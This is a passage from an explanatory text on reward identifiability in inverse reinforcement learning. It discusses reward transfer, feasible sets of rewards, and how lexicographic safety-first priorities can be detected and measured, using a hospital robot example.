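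Rolland and colleagues therefore also consider a weaker goal than recovering the full reward. They give a condition under which every reward that fits two agents leads to the best policy in a third environment. Limiting the reward to a weighted sum of known features also helps, because it leaves fewer unknowns. In practice, the observer also has to estimate the transition probabilities, and small errors can make the estimated matrix pass the test when the true one would fail.

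Without such conditions, moving a learned reward to a new environment is risky. Skalse and Abate prove that under all the standard models, a reward that fits the behaviour perfectly may lead to the wrong policy after any change in the transition probabilities, however small. Suppose a button leads to room A or room B with equal probability. A reward of +1,000,000 for A and −1,000,000 for B averages zero, so it doesn't affect behaviour. If the probability of A rises to 51%, the average rises to 20,000. A similar result holds for almost any change in the discount factor. These are worst cases, and a method that prefers modest rewards may do much better, but observing the behaviour doesn't guarantee that the learned reward will transfer.

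### Environments chosen by the observer

An observer who can alter the building can create informative differences instead of waiting for them. According to Cao and colleagues, Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that an observer who chooses suitable environments can identify a reward that depends only on the state, up to scale and an added constant. Rolland and colleagues mention only the constant in their summary, but an agent that makes no mistakes can't reveal the scale either, because doubling every reward never changes which policy is best.

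All the identifiability results above assume that the agent has a single reward, so they don't cover an agent with lexicographic priorities. A researcher who applies them to such an agent will either recover a single reward or find that none fits.

The observer can still test for strict priorities by choosing the robot's environment. She could swap the buttons, which would reveal a robot that only wants to press green. If she then made the ward safe, a robot that wants its charger would stay at the dock, while one that puts safety first and work second would go to the ward.

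The remaining possibility is that the robot has a large but finite penalty. If it still stays at the dock when the observer cuts the risk in the ward to one in a million, the penalty must be above a million. But as with travelers who always take the faster trip, such tests never set an upper limit. The observer can settle the matter only if the robot clearly chooses the ward while some risk remains, which would rule out strict priority for safety.

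### Working with a set of rewards

Behaviour is often consistent with more than one reward, so researchers increasingly work with the whole set of rewards that fit it, called the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of this set and treat it as the true reward. They propose making the choice whose worst result across the feasible set is least bad.

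For example, suppose the observer wants to know how much better the robot's usual policy is for the robot than an alternative, and the rewards in the feasible set give every answer from 2 to 10. The cautious answer is 6, which is wrong by at most 4. An arbitrary reward from the set might give 2, which could be wrong by 8. If new data narrow the range to between 5 and 7, the cautious answer is wrong by at most 1.

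Lazzati and Metelli call this worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the data for a given purpose. The same data can be perfectly informative for one purpose and nearly useless for another. If the purpose is to collect as much reward as the observed policy does, uninformativeness is zero, because an exact copy of that policy collects the same amount under every reward function.

With the framework, an observer can combine almost any kinds of evidence that limit what the reward can be, including demonstrations and comparisons, but must still assume a single reward.

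Others choose a simple reward from the set. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that may change over time, which makes the ambiguity worse because it arises again at every step. Their algorithm finds a sequence of rewards that explains the behaviour with as few changes as possible. It works backwards from the end of the record, keeping the reward constant for as long as that fits, then starting a new one. They also look for rewards that combine as few features as possible.

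A simple explanation can still be wrong. Suppose the robot works in the ward at night, when the ward is empty, and returns to its dock in the morning. If the observer's model leaves out the patients, the algorithm may infer a reward that favors the ward at night and the dock by day. A robot with fixed priorities, safety first and work second, would do the same.

### If we knew every preference over gambles

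Suppose the observer could ask the agent to compare any two gambles, and the agent always answered truthfully and without mistakes. She could tell that it has lexicographic priorities, because its answers would violate continuity. Hausner's theorem also gives how much freedom remains in choosing the lists of numbers that represent such an agent's preferences.

As Shakerinava and colleagues state this part of the theorem, we can replace a list of utilities *u* with *Au* + *b*. Here *b* is any list of constants, and *A* is a square table of numbers that has positive entries on its diagonal and zeros above it. With two objectives, this means

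new first utility = *a* × *u₁* + a constant

new second utility = *d* × *u₂* + *m* × *u₁* + a constant,

where *a* and *d* must be positive but *m* can be any number. The first utility is as well determined as an ordinary one, with only its zero and unit left to choose. The second is determined only up to adding multiples of the first. With three objectives, the third can also include multiples of both higher ones.

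Suppose an agent ranks three options by safety and then by speed. The last two columns give two possible versions of its second objective.

| Option | Safety | Speed | Speed + 100 × safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 5 | 95 |
| Y | 0.9 | 3 | 93 |
| Z | 0.8 | 10 | 90 |

With safety first, both versions rank X first, Y second and Z third. X and Y are equally safe, so adding 100 times their safety raises both scores by 90 and X stays ahead by 2. Z is less safe, so it ranks last whatever its second score. Both versions also rank all gambles between the three options the same way, because the same argument applies to average safety and average scores.

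If we remove safety as the first objective, the two versions of the second objective rank the options differently. Speed alone puts Z first, while speed plus 100 times safety puts it last. X ranks above Z if the multiple of safety is more than 50, and below Z if it is less. The multiple can even be negative, as in speed minus 100 times safety, which rewards danger. As long as safety remains the first objective, no comparison between gambles could tell these versions apart.

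The earlier choice between a corridor and a tunnel shows why this might matter to a designer. An injury had a two-part utility of (−1, 0), but the robot would have ranked every gamble the same way with (−1, −10,000), so its preferences don't determine how much ordinary reward an injury is worth. If the designer dropped the safety objective and trained another robot on the second number alone, the new robot would take the corridor if that number were 0 for an injury and the tunnel if it were −10,000.

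The ambiguity is harmless as long as safety remains the first objective. It becomes a problem when someone uses the second objective on its own, or asks what the agent would prefer without the safety objective.

### How a threshold can settle it

A threshold on safety can remove this ambiguity, because the second objective then decides between options that differ in safety. If the agent treats any difference in safety smaller than 0.15 as a tie, X and Z tie on safety. An agent whose second objective is speed then takes Z, and one whose second objective is speed plus 100 times safety takes X.

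The observer can also measure the multiple by keeping X fixed and raising Z's speed until the agent switches to Z. If the multiple is *m*, the agent switches when Z's speed passes 5 + 0.1 × *m*. An agent that cares only about speed switches at 5, and one that adds 100 times safety to speed switches at 15. Hausner's theorem doesn't rule this out, because an agent with such a threshold can have cyclic preferences and so no longer meets the theorem's conditions.

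This affects how we read fitted models. In LORI's second reward for liver transplants, need had almost no weight compared with benefit. With a threshold on the first reward, that small weight describes how the model chooses between patients with similar needs. Under a strict ordering without thresholds, any other weight on the first reward would have fitted equally well.

The method only works on pairs whose difference in safety is below the threshold, and the observer may not know the threshold. If the agent keeps choosing X however fast Z becomes, the threshold may be smaller than their 0.1 difference in safety, or the multiple may be larger than any she has tested. She can try options that are closer in safety, but if the agent never gives up any safety for speed, she can't tell a very small threshold from none.
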